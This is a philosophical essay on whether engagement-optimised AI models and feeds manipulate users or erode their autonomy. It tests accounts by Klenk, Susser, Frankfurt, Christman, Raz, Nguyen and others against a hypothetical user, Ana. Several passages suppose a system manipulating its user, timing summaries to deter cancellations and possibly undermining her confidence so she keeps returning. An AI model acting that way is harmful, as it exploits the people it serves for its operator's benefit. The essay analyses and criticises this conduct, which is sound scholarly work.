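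Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out nagging and sulking, which Tonya may fully understand while she gives in to them. Other philosophers therefore treat at least some manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug to stay on good terms.

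Ana is under very little pressure. A closed-loop system that depends on retaining its users will tend to drop the kinds of influence that feel like pressure and keep the ones people don't mind. An account of manipulation based on pressure will therefore miss continuous influence where it is most effective.

In 2025 Noggle tried to explain trickery and pressure with a single account of manipulation. On his view, manipulation is influence that works by inducing mistakes. Trickery induces false beliefs, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. Probably not everyone who gives in to a sulk is acting against their better judgment, since peace at home is a good reason to give in. But the account fits the late-evening suggestions if Ana buys things at eleven at night that she would turn down at noon. Whether she does depends partly on what she thinks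 of the purchases later, and so far she is very fond of the workshop.

### Hidden influence

The best-known account among critics of online services is *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Being hidden distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open. The manipulator exploits weaknesses in how someone thinks or feels to steer their decision towards the manipulator's own ends. The target need not believe anything false. In a passage that Klenk discusses in *(Online) Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explain that influence is hidden when people are not conscious of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision.

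One of their cases dates from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen at moments when they felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not use the research to target advertisements. Targeting advertisements this way would be a clear example, because the advertisement would depend on a passing weakness and the teenager would not know why it had appeared just then.

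Another of their cases is less clear. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them that they were $10 short of making $330. The figure was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal, so the message could keep them driving. Drivers could see the message and easily guess that Uber wanted them to drive more, but they might not notice why an arbitrary target influenced them.

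It therefore matters what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists as candidates the outcome the manipulator wants, the psychological mechanism, and the way the influence came about. If hiding the last were enough, any unlabelled influence from generative AI would be manipulative, including a correct answer about when the next bus leaves.

Hidden influence fits Ana's case better than trickery or pressure does. She does not know that her weekly summary comes on Saturday because she is less likely to open the settings page then, and she couldn't work it out by thinking hard. The late-evening suggestions may also exploit a weakness, if she buys because she is tired. But the reason for the timing of the reminder to ring her brother is just as hidden. It moved to nine because she acts on it then, perhaps because she has finished dinner, which is hardly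 a vulnerability. Only some of the hidden influence on Ana exploits a weakness, and the system need not distinguish that part from the rest, since it records only that both timings work.

### Disclosed but unseen

The company could tell Ana everything, but that might not meet this criticism if she has stopped noticing the feed, as the carpenter in Susser's comparison stops noticing the hammer. Philosophers of technology call such tools "transparent", meaning that users look straight through them. (In politics the word means nearly the opposite, that outsiders can see how an institution works.) Good designers try to make tools transparent in the first sense. "Tools should be noticed only when they break," wrote Don Norman, an influential writer on design.

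Susser starts from the claim that people make most everyday choices quickly and rely on how the options are arranged. Software increasingly does the arranging. People who are used to the software notice the options rather than the software, so they don't allow for the arrangement when they choose, even if they could describe it when asked. Yeung's cafeteria sign would probably lose its effect for the same reason. Customers would read on the first day that the staff had moved the fruit to the front, but by the third month they would see the fruit without thinking about its placement.

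People start to notice a hammer when it fails to drive the nail, and a website when it loads slowly. Ana's feed may never draw her attention in this way, because it can influence her against her own interests while running smoothly. Friction also makes people close an app, so a system that learns from her reactions will tend to remove the moments when she might have noticed it.

The argument is plausible, though Susser supports it with philosophy and examples, not experiments. It also proves less than it seems to. A customer who has stopped seeing the sign can read it again, so the influence isn't hidden in the sense Susser defined with Roessler and Nissenbaum, which requires that people could not easily become aware of it. We would hardly say that the manager began to manipulate customers once they got used to the sign. Ana is worse off than the customers because she would see only what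 was in the feed even if she gave it her full attention.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk thinks hiddenness is the wrong test for manipulation, and borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Even if Janice knows exactly what Mike is doing, she still feels guilty.

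Two of Klenk's other cases are closer to Ana's. Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans for children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Marianne, a moderate Republican, comes away from Twitter angrier even though she knows that the radicals she follows want to make her angry and believes that the feed favours posts like theirs.

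Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, describe how defenders of the hidden-influence account could reply. They could say that an open guilt trip is really coercion, or that people may know in general that Facebook is manipulating them but lose sight of it while absorbed in the feed. The second reply is close to Susser's point about familiar tools, and it fits Marianne's case fairly well. Neither reply fits Janice's case, because she sees what her father is doing and going is still a good option for her. Her case seems to show that some manipulation is open. Hiding may still explain what is troubling about most online manipulation.

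Klenk also argues more generally that if manipulation must be hidden, nobody who sees through an attempt has been manipulated. Whether a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride manipulates him would then depend on whether the buyer notices, which may be a matter of luck, and buyers might even acquire a duty to see through such tricks. These objections are weaker than the examples. A liar also deceives people only if they believe the lie, and we can still say that a liar nobody believes tried to deceive them. We also don't blame someone who is punched for failing to duck. Klenk argues more convincingly that if influence stops counting as manipulation once people notice it, governments will be tempted to educate the public instead of regulating companies.

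### Good reasons as levers

Manipulation may need neither to be hidden nor to interfere with reasoning. Gorin (2014) argues for the second point in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* In one of his examples, Candidate Green is running for president only to cut greenhouse gases, but she knows that making this her main promise would lose her the election. She finds out which other policies are popular, adopts them, argues for them persuasively and wins. Even if those policies were also the right ones, so that the voters chose for good reasons that Green had given them, Gorin thinks that she manipulated them.

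The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and pass off bad ones as good. Gorin answers that people who care only about whether a reason works will use a good one whenever it works better.

An assistant could easily be in Green's position. Suppose it tells Ana, truthfully, that she has not spoken to her brother for three weeks and that he had a job interview on Tuesday. Those are good reasons to ring him. But if the assistant chose that message because similar ones get more taps, it would have sent a worse reason, or a sad picture unrelated to her brother, if that got more taps.

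Green's case is consistent with the hidden-influence account, because the voters don't know what she is after. Guilt may well be clouding Janice's reasoning, so her case is compatible with the idea that manipulation interferes with reasoning. Taken together, though, the two cases suggest that we should look less at what happens in the target's mind and more at how the manipulator chooses a method.

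Klenk's own definition does this. A person manipulates someone by aiming to make them do, think or feel something, while disregarding whether the chosen method reveals to them any reasons they may have for it. Klenk calls this careless influence. To test for it, we ask whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. For the meditation app Headspace, we would ask whether the designers would have sent their "Mindful Moments" notifications even if these had shown nobody a reason to be mindful. If so, because notifications keep people opening the app, then the designers are manipulating their users. (Klenk's article attaches this verdict to the opposite answer, but that must be a slip, given the definition.)

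On this account, Green and the salesman are both manipulators. Mike is a harder case than Klenk allows. As Barnhill describes him, he thinks Janice *ought* to feel guilty, so he may believe he is showing her a reason. If he is sincere, the careless account may not count him as a manipulator, and the same goes for any zealot who frightens people because he thinks fear will help them see the truth.

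On this account, almost everything Ana's assistant does is manipulation. If the company rewards the system only for her responses, the system would have adjusted her reminders and drafts in the same way whether or not the changes helped her see a reason for anything.

### Who is the manipulator?

The philosopher Marcia Baron has pointed out that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you hadn't meant to and hadn't realised you were doing it. Most accounts therefore require a manipulator to have an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different notifications and layouts and keeps those that raise engagement, purchases or votes for a candidate. It may well keep some that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. But the algorithm may have no beliefs about Ana, and the engineers have never heard of her.

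One answer is that the designers' aims are enough for manipulation. Baron thinks a manipulator needs only to aim at getting people to do something and be reckless about how. This fits the company fairly well, since it wants Ana to renew and has left the method to the system.

Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, explain why people who hand this work over remain responsible for it. They describe a choice architect as someone who selects, from a set of possible arrangements, the one most likely to achieve an objective. Software can do this much faster. They then imagine a restaurant that automates its menu in stages. At first, someone designs a printed menu to steer diners towards the profitable dishes. Then an app switches between a daytime and an evening menu at five o'clock, and nobody would think the designer any less responsible for that. Finally, a learning system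 uses data about each diner to compose a separate menu for them, with the goal of long-term profit, and no one at the company can explain why a particular diner got a particular menu.

Some writers see a "responsibility gap" at this last stage, because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. Mills and Sætra reply that people are still there behind a "veil of complexity". These people programmed the system, decided where to use it, told it what to maximise and which parts of the menu it could change, and shaped the data it learned from. In Ana's case, nobody chose Saturday for the weekly summary, but somebody decided that the system should reduce cancellations, and somebody let it vary the timing of a message meant to help users keep an eye on their habits.

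This is a good argument about who is responsible for the system, but it doesn't show that the system's influence was manipulation. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite without having bitten anyone, and a company can be responsible for an influence that none of its staff intended or would recognise. Susser adds that large teams build these products, so no single person may feel responsible for the effects, though that does not absolve the team. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt go further and argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from what many people do, much as collective action does, and that we can't trace it to any one person's intentions.

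We might look instead at what the system is for. Some orchids resemble female wasps so closely that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. Biologists call this deception, although the flower intends nothing, because the resemblance evolved by fooling wasps. Similarly, Ana's summary comes on Saturday because that reduced cancellations, so the timing has a function regardless of what anyone intended. In another chapter of the collection, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson consider changing the concept of manipulation so that machines can literally manipulate people. They also consider the more cautious option of speaking as if machines could.

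An appeal to function lets us describe what is happening to Ana without knowing what anyone intended, but it settles too little. A really good recipe also keeps her subscribed, and the system may show it to her for the same reason it shows her the Saturday summary. To tell the two apart, we would have to say how each one works, perhaps that the summary exploits a lapse of attention, and the distinction would then depend mostly on that detail rather than on function. It is also hard to resent an orchid for what it does, and if function is all there is to manipulation, Ana likewise has nobody to complain to.

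Klenk's definition avoids much of the difficulty because it requires little of the manipulator. People at the company could manipulate Ana without having a plan for her, if they wanted her to renew and did not care whether what moved her was a reason. Nys and Engelen, also in the collection, observe that the designers of commercial websites are typically indifferent to their users' aims, even when they happen to share them.

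It is less clear whether the system itself can be careless. A falling rock has no regard for people either, and we don't call it careless. Klenk suggested that machines might be able to influence people only carelessly, since most of them could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That description is now dated, because an assistant that drafts Ana's letters can explain very well why she might want to ring her brother. But an assistant that can state a reason may not choose a message because it states one, and training that uses only taps does not reward it for choosing messages that way.

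Indifference looks like the most useful of these tests for continuous influence, mainly because outsiders could check for it. A ranking has no intentions, and its designers will often say sincerely that they meant no harm, but companies keep records of what they measured. If this company compared ten versions of a renewal message and looked only at how many people renewed, it is fairly clear that it cared little about the message's other effects.

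### When no single step is manipulative

A pattern of influence can be manipulative even if each step, taken alone, would be innocent. A teenager who asks once for a new phone is making a request. By the fortieth time she is nagging, although no single request marked the change. Gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgment or memory, can also consist of small, ordinary remarks. "Are you sure you locked the door?" is usually a kind question, but it is cruel when it's part of such a campaign.

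A plan can connect such steps. In Gorin's purest example, a man intends to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends the time until then winning the friend's trust by giving sensible advice, offering sound arguments and criticising liars. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating his friend with every piece of good advice, and a friend who read about the plan in the man's diary would surely agree. Nagging, which works because people get tired of saying no, needs much less of a plan.

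Ana's year does not closely resemble either of these, because nobody planned it and she doesn't seem worn down. The closed loop connects the steps, so we can assess the rule the system used to choose them. If that rule favours whatever gets a response and takes no account of reasons, the method is careless in Klenk's sense, and the system has used it all year. No single suggestion has to be sinister for this to hold, just as the teenager's first request didn't have to be.

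Still, a pattern can change someone a great deal without manipulating them. Suppose the assistant corrects Ana's drafts, its corrections are good, and by December she won't send a letter without it. If it writes better letters than she does, her doubt about her own judgment is accurate and nobody has tricked her, although her doubt and dependence look a little like the effects of gaslighting from outside. It would be quite different if the system had also learned to correct good sentences because users who feel unsure of themselves come back more often. Ana might not be able to tell which had happened.

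### Whether the careless account condemns too much

Klenk expects critics to say that his view counts far too much influence as careless. Most sellers don't care whether a display helps customers see a reason to buy. Parents distract toddlers because toddlers are too young to understand reasons, and a cafeteria manager may put the fruit first only because it works. By the same test, an engineer who installs a speed hump is manipulating drivers. Klenk even accepts that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, though most philosophers treat the two as distinct.

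Such a broad definition causes practical problems, as Klenk recognises in other people's definitions. Kenton and colleagues, writing about the safety of language models, defined manipulation widely to cover as many dangers as possible. Klenk objects that this can obscure what manipulation is and place too many requirements on designers. Critics could make much the same objection to defining manipulation as careless influence.

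Klenk replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. The concept identifies a kind of influence, and we need a separate moral argument to show when that influence is acceptable, as it often is with small children. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of what people do to smooth over awkwardness is manipulative.

The reply is consistent, but if we accept it, critics of these systems can no longer object to an influence just by calling it manipulative, as people usually do. If the nine o'clock reminder and the Saturday summary are both manipulation, and manipulation may be harmless, we still have to find out what is wrong with the summary.

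According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, but that circumstances can sometimes outweigh it and sometimes remove it altogether, as they do for trickery in games. Ana wants to ring her brother, and she would probably be pleased to learn why the reminder comes at nine. That seems to remove the presumption. It seems to remain for the summary, because she would hardly be pleased to learn why it comes on Saturday.

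Barnhill suggests that in practice we should worry less about the definition and ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint. Cohen, who doubts that any definition can cover every case, lists features to look for, such as whether the influence exploits weaknesses, lacks transparency, has unwanted effects, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. The Saturday summary has nearly all of these features, while the reminder is at most a little opaque.

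Ana's fading interest in the city budget is harder to classify. She expected the feed to learn from what she read, and it isn't clear that the system exploited any weakness when it did. The effect isn't unwanted either, since she doesn't miss the city news. But she would have minded losing it a year ago, and none of these definitions settles whether her indifference now is a reason for others to stop worrying.

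## The view that autonomy depends on how a person's values were formed

Ana does not miss the city news, and she is very fond of her workshop. On the most influential modern account of autonomy, her present attitudes more or less determine which of her values are her own. Critics of that account think it also matters how she came to have those attitudes.

### Whether Ana approves of her own desires

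In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the desires people have from the desires they want to have. An addict may crave a drug and yet want his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called this kind of want a second-order volition. According to Pomona College's teaching notes on Frankfurt's article, the unwilling addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. As a test of autonomy, this means that a desire is a person's own if she approves of it on reflection. Frankfurt also required the approval to be wholehearted.

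Ana is glad to be someone who restores furniture, so that desire passes the test. Her desire to buy tools at eleven at night fails if she wishes she could stop but keeps buying them. The test is useful because a person who disowns a desire gives us a good reason to look into it.

A person's approval of her own desire is much weaker evidence of autonomy when the influence that gave her the desire may also have made her approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that when others manipulate or oppress a person, her judgments about her desires may be just as tainted as the desires. Requiring her to approve of those judgments too doesn't help, since that further approval would also need checking.

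This problem is worse in a closed loop, where the system is trained on the reactions of the people it influences. Suppose the company asks Ana every month how happy she is with her assistant, and trains the system on users' answers. The system then also learns to elicit approval, so we can't tell from a high score whether it serves her well or has become good at getting high scores.

In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) sets out the standard example against Frankfurt, a pair of "psychological twins" with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Any test based only on their present minds must give the same result for both, though most of us want to say that only the first is autonomous. Weimer reads Frankfurt as accepting that there is no difference. That position is consistent, but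 it means that nobody could object on grounds of autonomy to an influence that was thorough enough. Frankfurt himself seems somewhat uneasy about this. He wrote that people feel a lack of freedom when they know that their will matches their second-order volitions only by "a happy chance". It is hard to see why Ana should feel any freer if a company that sells chisels brought about the match.

### Whether she would have resisted

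On a historical account of autonomy, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how they came to hold it. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made and tries to work out which influences matter. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the resulting conditions. Put in terms of Ana's case, her desire to restore furniture is autonomous if:

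1. She did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

If someone had shown Ana each adjustment as it happened, she would have shrugged, because one more video about varnish is nothing to resist. If someone had told her in January that by December she would no longer know what the council was arguing about, she would probably have changed the settings. Both are descriptions of the same process, and the first condition does not settle which of them she should have been attending to. It also matters when we ask her, since by October the process had changed how much she minded. (Whether the earlier or the later Ana should judge is a hard enough problem to have formal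 models of its own.)

The second condition most obviously rules out things like hypnosis. A feed that Ana has stopped noticing is a milder case, because she can still think about her interests but the feed gives her no occasion to. Christman's conditions are also hard to apply to her fading interest in the city budget, because they concern desires that develop and this is one she has lost. In a reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the model to values, character traits and tendencies, so perhaps we can treat her indifference as a trait and apply the same conditions to it.

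Mele objected that a good history isn't enough. In one of his examples, which Weimer retells, an addiction specialist called Alice makes herself a heroin addict to study addiction. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous and finds that she can't stop. She chose to develop the desire freely and after careful thought, but she no longer seems self-governing with respect to it. Similarly, Ana may have chosen her evening reminders sensibly and still be unable, a year later, to leave her phone alone after nine.

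Christman has since changed the account. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the 2009 version, which requires that Ana be able to act on a value and reflect on it critically. It also requires that she would not feel alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, knowing how it arose and with nothing distorting her thinking. To be alienated, she would have to feel constrained by the value, not just mildly regret it, and judge that it had no place in any account of her life that she could accept.

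Suppose the company gave Ana its log of her year. In February she watched one video about chairs to the end, the system showed her two more, and more followed. She would probably laugh, since plenty of people owe a hobby to an accident, and finding one through a feed is no worse than finding one through an uncle. She might feel differently about the entries showing that the system had learned when she was most likely to buy. The revised test, unlike Frankfurt's, therefore gives Ana a reason to ask for a history that the company has and she doesn't.

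This standard for autonomy may be too easy to meet, though. Quante argues that, on this account, alienation counts against autonomy only when it is so deep that a person can hardly present a settled sense of herself to others. Ana could be quite unhappy about her year and still count as autonomous. Weimer raises the more damaging problem for a case like hers, which is that her reaction to the log would come from the mind she has now. A careful brainwasher would also make people more accepting of brainwashing. Nobody did that to Ana on purpose, but a year with a pleasant and useful assistant may well have made her more accepting of assistants.

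### Options, abilities and other people

The philosopher Joseph Raz was less concerned with where each desire came from. As Penner summarises his account in *Taking Raz Seriously*, an autonomous person is part-author of her own life. She needs the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. If she has all three, we can reasonably ask her what she has made of her life.

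To test Ana's abilities, we would want to know whether she can still plan a week or write a difficult letter by herself. Her letters are shorter, but we can't tell from that whether she has lost the ability. Whether she was independent depends on the disputed question of what counts as manipulation. She lacked independence for most of the year if careless influence counts, but mainly in the late evenings if only the exploitation of weaknesses does.

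The condition about options is the most interesting one here because Ana has plenty of them, but an option she never notices does little for her. She could find the report on the city budget by searching for it. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, a blog post about a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, describes an "autonomy paradox", in which a constant supply of personalised choices makes people feel more autonomous while the same personalisation steers them. The post's author says the idea came from reading and everyday observation, not from an experiment or a dataset, so it remains a conjecture about how people feel.

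Philosophers also disagree about which options matter to autonomy. Raz held that bad options add nothing to its value, so Ana would have lost nothing of value if her assistant had hidden only bad options from her. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to options that are in some respect immoral. Wall also thinks that surroundings that support autonomy have a conservative side, which is in tension with eagerly adopting new technology. Ana's town may illustrate this tension, because if enough of her neighbours lose interest in local news as she did, the local paper will close, and she will not be able to take up her old interest again even if she wants to.

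Relational accounts of autonomy give other people a larger role, and Baumann (2008) distinguishes two versions of them in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*. In the causal version, relationships help people develop and keep using the abilities that autonomy requires. We would therefore ask whether the people and systems around Ana help her keep using her judgment. A friend who disagreed with her about the council would do that, but a feed that stops showing her the subject without telling her does not. In the constitutive version, part of being autonomous is having a certain position among other people, so we would have to ask whether Ana has that position, however well her mind is working.

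Some writers who take the constitutive view hold that a person who lives under someone else's command isn't autonomous, even if she freely chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a drawback, that only ways of life the theorist approves of would then count as autonomous. We would have to say that nuns and soldiers had given up their autonomy, and many of them would disagree. It would be equally hasty to decide that Ana isn't autonomous just because she lets a machine run her diary. The philosopher Paul Benson's more modest requirement, that people must be able to trust their own capacity to make decisions, is easier to accept. If Ana came to depend on the assistant's corrections, she would have lost some of that trust, however good her letters were.

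### Supports for thinking and feeling

Ana's surroundings influence her, but she also uses them to think. Her assistant stores her appointments, contacts and half-written letters, and she no longer tries to remember most of this information. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he relies on it much as other people rely on memory.

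The philosopher Neil Levy concludes from this, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, that interfering with someone's brain is not especially problematic just because the brain is inside the head. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, quotes two principles from Levy's earlier book. The strong principle is that the mind extends into the world, so altering the external things a person thinks with is, other things being equal, as serious as altering the brain. The weak principle is that altering those things is as serious only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes in them.

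Heinrichs points out that the strong principle depends on the further premise that everything contributing to a mind has the same moral value, which is hard to believe. Covering the paper on which someone is doing sums is rude, but using a magnetic pulse to disable the part of their brain that does them is surely worse. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong principle, and keeps the weak one only after substantial changes.

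The weak principle is enough here, and it does not depend on the Otto example. *Extended mind control* (2006), a blog post about a talk on this subject, reports a comment by Chalmers that parity doesn't really require minds to extend beyond the head, only that outside causes affect them. The speaker had complained that people worry about neuroscientists inventing mind-control devices but ignore marketers' and social psychologists' far more advanced research on manipulation.

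We object to tampering with someone's brain partly because the victim can't detect it, it affects much of what she thinks, and it may be permanent. Suppose somebody quietly altered Ana's calendar and messages so that she missed her brother's birthday and believed that an old friend had stopped writing. She would be as unlikely to detect this as a change in her brain, and it would affect a good deal of what she thought and felt. But permanence is much less of a worry, because she could restore her calendar from a backup.

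The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel raise a different objection, which Levy tries to answer in *Cognitive Enhancement*. They argue that direct interventions in the brain bypass a person's psychological capacities, and so produce states the person has less control over. Ana's calendar differs from such interventions because she reads it and could doubt its entries. But the calendar is useful because she doesn't doubt it, and she would lose most of its benefit if she checked every appointment against a second one. The more she relies on a support, the less her ability to doubt it protects her.

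Outside supports can also help people be autonomous. In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman (2025) mentions Anderson's argument that people need social "scaffolding", including buildings and technology as well as relationships, to develop and maintain autonomy. For example, a person who forgets appointments has more control over her life with a calendar.

The philosophers Ryan Timms and David Spurrett use the term "hostile scaffolding" for supports that depend on the same human ability to think with the help of outside things, but exploit the user for somebody else's benefit. Their examples include electronic gambling machines. Gamblers rely partly on a machine's lights and sounds to judge how they are doing, and many machines play a cheerful tune when a player has won back less than she staked. The tune affects how the player feels as well as what she believes.

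The Saturday timing of Ana's weekly summary fits this description because it makes the summary less useful for keeping track of her habits, which benefits the company. The idea is harder to apply to the assistant as a whole, which serves both Ana and the company most of the time. We would have to look at cases where their interests conflict and see whose interests it serves.

### When a measure replaces a value

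A tool that helps people pursue a goal can also change the goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases in which someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. Someone might buy a step counter to be healthy and enjoy being outdoors, but end up pacing indoors at midnight to reach ten thousand steps. Someone else might join a social network to talk to people and come to care about likes.

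This could easily happen to Ana. Suppose the assistant starts showing how many weeks in a row she has rung her brother. She wanted to be closer to him, but by the thirtieth week she may be ringing for two minutes from a station platform to keep the streak. She endorses ringing him, nobody has deceived her, and the number is correct. For Nguyen, part of the problem is that she has adopted a ready-made value when she could have worked out one that suited her own life. Her brother, for example, might have preferred a long visit in the spring to a call every week.

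Even a pedometer that never adapts to its owner can cause value capture, so a closed loop isn't necessary. A closed loop makes value capture more likely, though, because the system can learn only from something it can count, and whatever it counts is easy to display. But people also adopt measures without losing anything. A runner who trains by her watch for a season may enjoy running more, particularly if she can take the watch off afterwards.

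### Steering choices and taking over the work of choosing

In the cases so far, Ana makes her own decisions, however much the system influences them, but assistants can also take over the deciding. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two dangers to autonomy from AI systems that talk to people as a friend or carer might. In "stealth influence", a system frames and orders the options, or recommends one of them warmly, and the user chooses without noticing the pressure. In "substitution", the system gradually does the choosing. The user stops working out her own reasons, stops putting up with the discomfort of being undecided, and stops asking people who might disagree with her.

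Ana's feed steers her decisions. Her assistant began by drafting replies for convenience, but if she now lets it decide which invitations to accept and what to say to a friend who is ill, it is substituting for some of her own judgment. Xu and colleagues want systems to make alternatives visible, which helps with steering, and to support a user's own reasoning instead of supplying conclusions, which helps with substitution. Showing Ana three more options will not help her much if she has stopped wanting to choose.

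They also argue that both dangers can look like consent, since someone who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. They conclude that designers should never treat a user's agreement as authorisation, which goes too far. People leave their tax returns to an accountant for thirty years, forget how to do them, and are no less autonomous in any way that matters. If Ana's agreement could never authorise the assistant to act for her, she could not even let it handle her parking permit. A more reasonable worry concerns tasks where making the choices oneself is part of the point, such as writing to a sick friend, who would like to think that Ana had wondered what to say.

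### Why children may need stronger protection

If autonomy depends on how people acquire their values, influence should matter most while they are acquiring them. Smith and de Villiers-Botha make this argument about hypernudging in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*. Borrowing from Grafanaki, they divide a decision into an exploration phase, in which a person develops the values and feelings she will bring to it, and an application phase, in which she makes it. A child who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse is still drawing on that visit when she orders dinner at forty. Interfering with the exploration phase undermines the later decision as much as interfering while she makes it.

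Children are still doing the exploring that adults have already done much of, so the same hypernudge can affect many more of a child's later decisions. Smith and de Villiers-Botha compare this to starvation, which harms adults mostly at the time but also stunts a child's growth. Children also reveal more about themselves, understand less about what companies do with that information, and find it harder to get away. Hello Barbie, a talking doll released in 2015 and since discontinued, had a game in which a child chose shops for her family to run in a pretend town. If she gave her father the pet shop, the doll asked which animals he liked best. Her answers shaped later conversations, which encouraged her to reveal more and to want more Barbie products.

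Smith and de Villiers-Botha would prohibit most hypernudging of children, except where it clearly and significantly benefits the child and the people doing it have a mandate from society and are accountable for the results, as parents and teachers are. They accept that if a company's software detects that a teenager is depressed, the company should not nudge her to talk to her parents, even though that might be very good for her. They leave open whether the company should alert somebody else. Many parents would prefer the nudge, and a rule that forbids it needs to include a quick way to reach someone who is allowed to act.

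They argue that existing law does not do this, because European and South African data protection rules focus on privacy and consent, and it is often a parent who consents. That consent makes it lawful to collect a child's data, but does little to control how a company then uses the data to influence what the child comes to care about.

Their evidence that hypernudging changes values is weaker than their argument. They say Facebook's emotion experiment led more than 300,000 users to feel negative emotions, but the experiment found only tiny changes in what users wrote. They also describe a 2010 campaign by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica to make voting unpopular among young people in Trinidad and Tobago, but concede that its effect is hard to determine. The case for caution depends more on the stakes than on this evidence. Researchers would need to wait about fifteen years to find out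 whether a feed had changed a six-year-old's adult values, and by then she would have been exposed to it throughout her childhood.

Xu and colleagues generally oppose sorting users into vulnerable groups, but they add a reason for using age as a signal. An adult in difficulty often shows some sign of it in conversation. They think the main risk to a child is that she learns what to expect from a relationship through thousands of ordinary conversations, before she can question those expectations. No single conversation would look wrong, so a system could recognize the risk only from her age.

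### The objection from upbringing

Long before Ana had an assistant, her mother took her to council meetings, her school taught her that citizens should keep informed, and her friends teased her out of several opinions. She consented to none of this. If a person's values are their own only when no one else put them there, then nobody's values are their own. Even the language in which Ana reflects on her values came from other people. A child has to be raised in some way, just as a feed has to show its items in some order.

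A historical account can't simply accept this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, because we use the idea to explain why they are responsible for what they do and why others may not run their lives. So defenders need a further standard that separates an acceptable upbringing from an unacceptable one, and we can then ask which side Ana's assistant falls on.

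Openness to revision is one candidate. Most people can reject what their parents taught them, and many do. Mele proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she should. This condition explains what has gone wrong for Alice. Most ordinary upbringings meet it, and so does Ana's assistant, rather easily. If she read the city news every morning for two weeks, her feed would probably fill up with it again, whereas many parents would not adapt as readily to a child who changed religion.

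But being able to revise a value is of little use to someone who never thinks to question it. Ana passes Mele's test partly because she never considers whether to shed her new indifference. Weimer makes the related point that implanted values may leave a person's ability to reflect intact and still be so central to her that she judges everything else by them. Openness to revision therefore looks necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. As a test, it detects influence that leaves people stuck, as addiction does, more reliably than influence that leaves them content.

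Another reply appeals to the variety of influences that form a person's values. Smith and de Villiers-Botha describe someone raised from infancy in an isolated cult. She endorses the cult's values, but she has never met an idea that contradicts them and has had no chance to conceive of any others. An ordinary child hears different ideas at home, at school and in the playground, and can compare them, so no single influence has to be neutral.

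This reply better explains why we react differently to the cult and the family. Of the replies, it also counts most heavily against an assistant like Ana's, because one system ranks her news, suggests her purchases and helps with her letters. A feed with hundreds of voices still has only one source in the relevant sense if a single rule picks them all. But Ana had decades of other influences before she installed the assistant, and she still has a brother and neighbours. A child who grew up with such an assistant would be much closer to the cult. It is hard to say how much variety is enough. People in remote villages once grew up with one church and very few books, and we don't usually conclude that their values weren't their own.

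The remaining reply concerns whom the process serves. Good parents shape a child for the child's sake and try to raise an adult who can manage without them. A company that shapes a child's tastes to sell toys has no such aim. Most people would draw the same distinction between a mother and a talking doll, and it is part of what Smith and de Villiers-Botha mean by legitimate interference.

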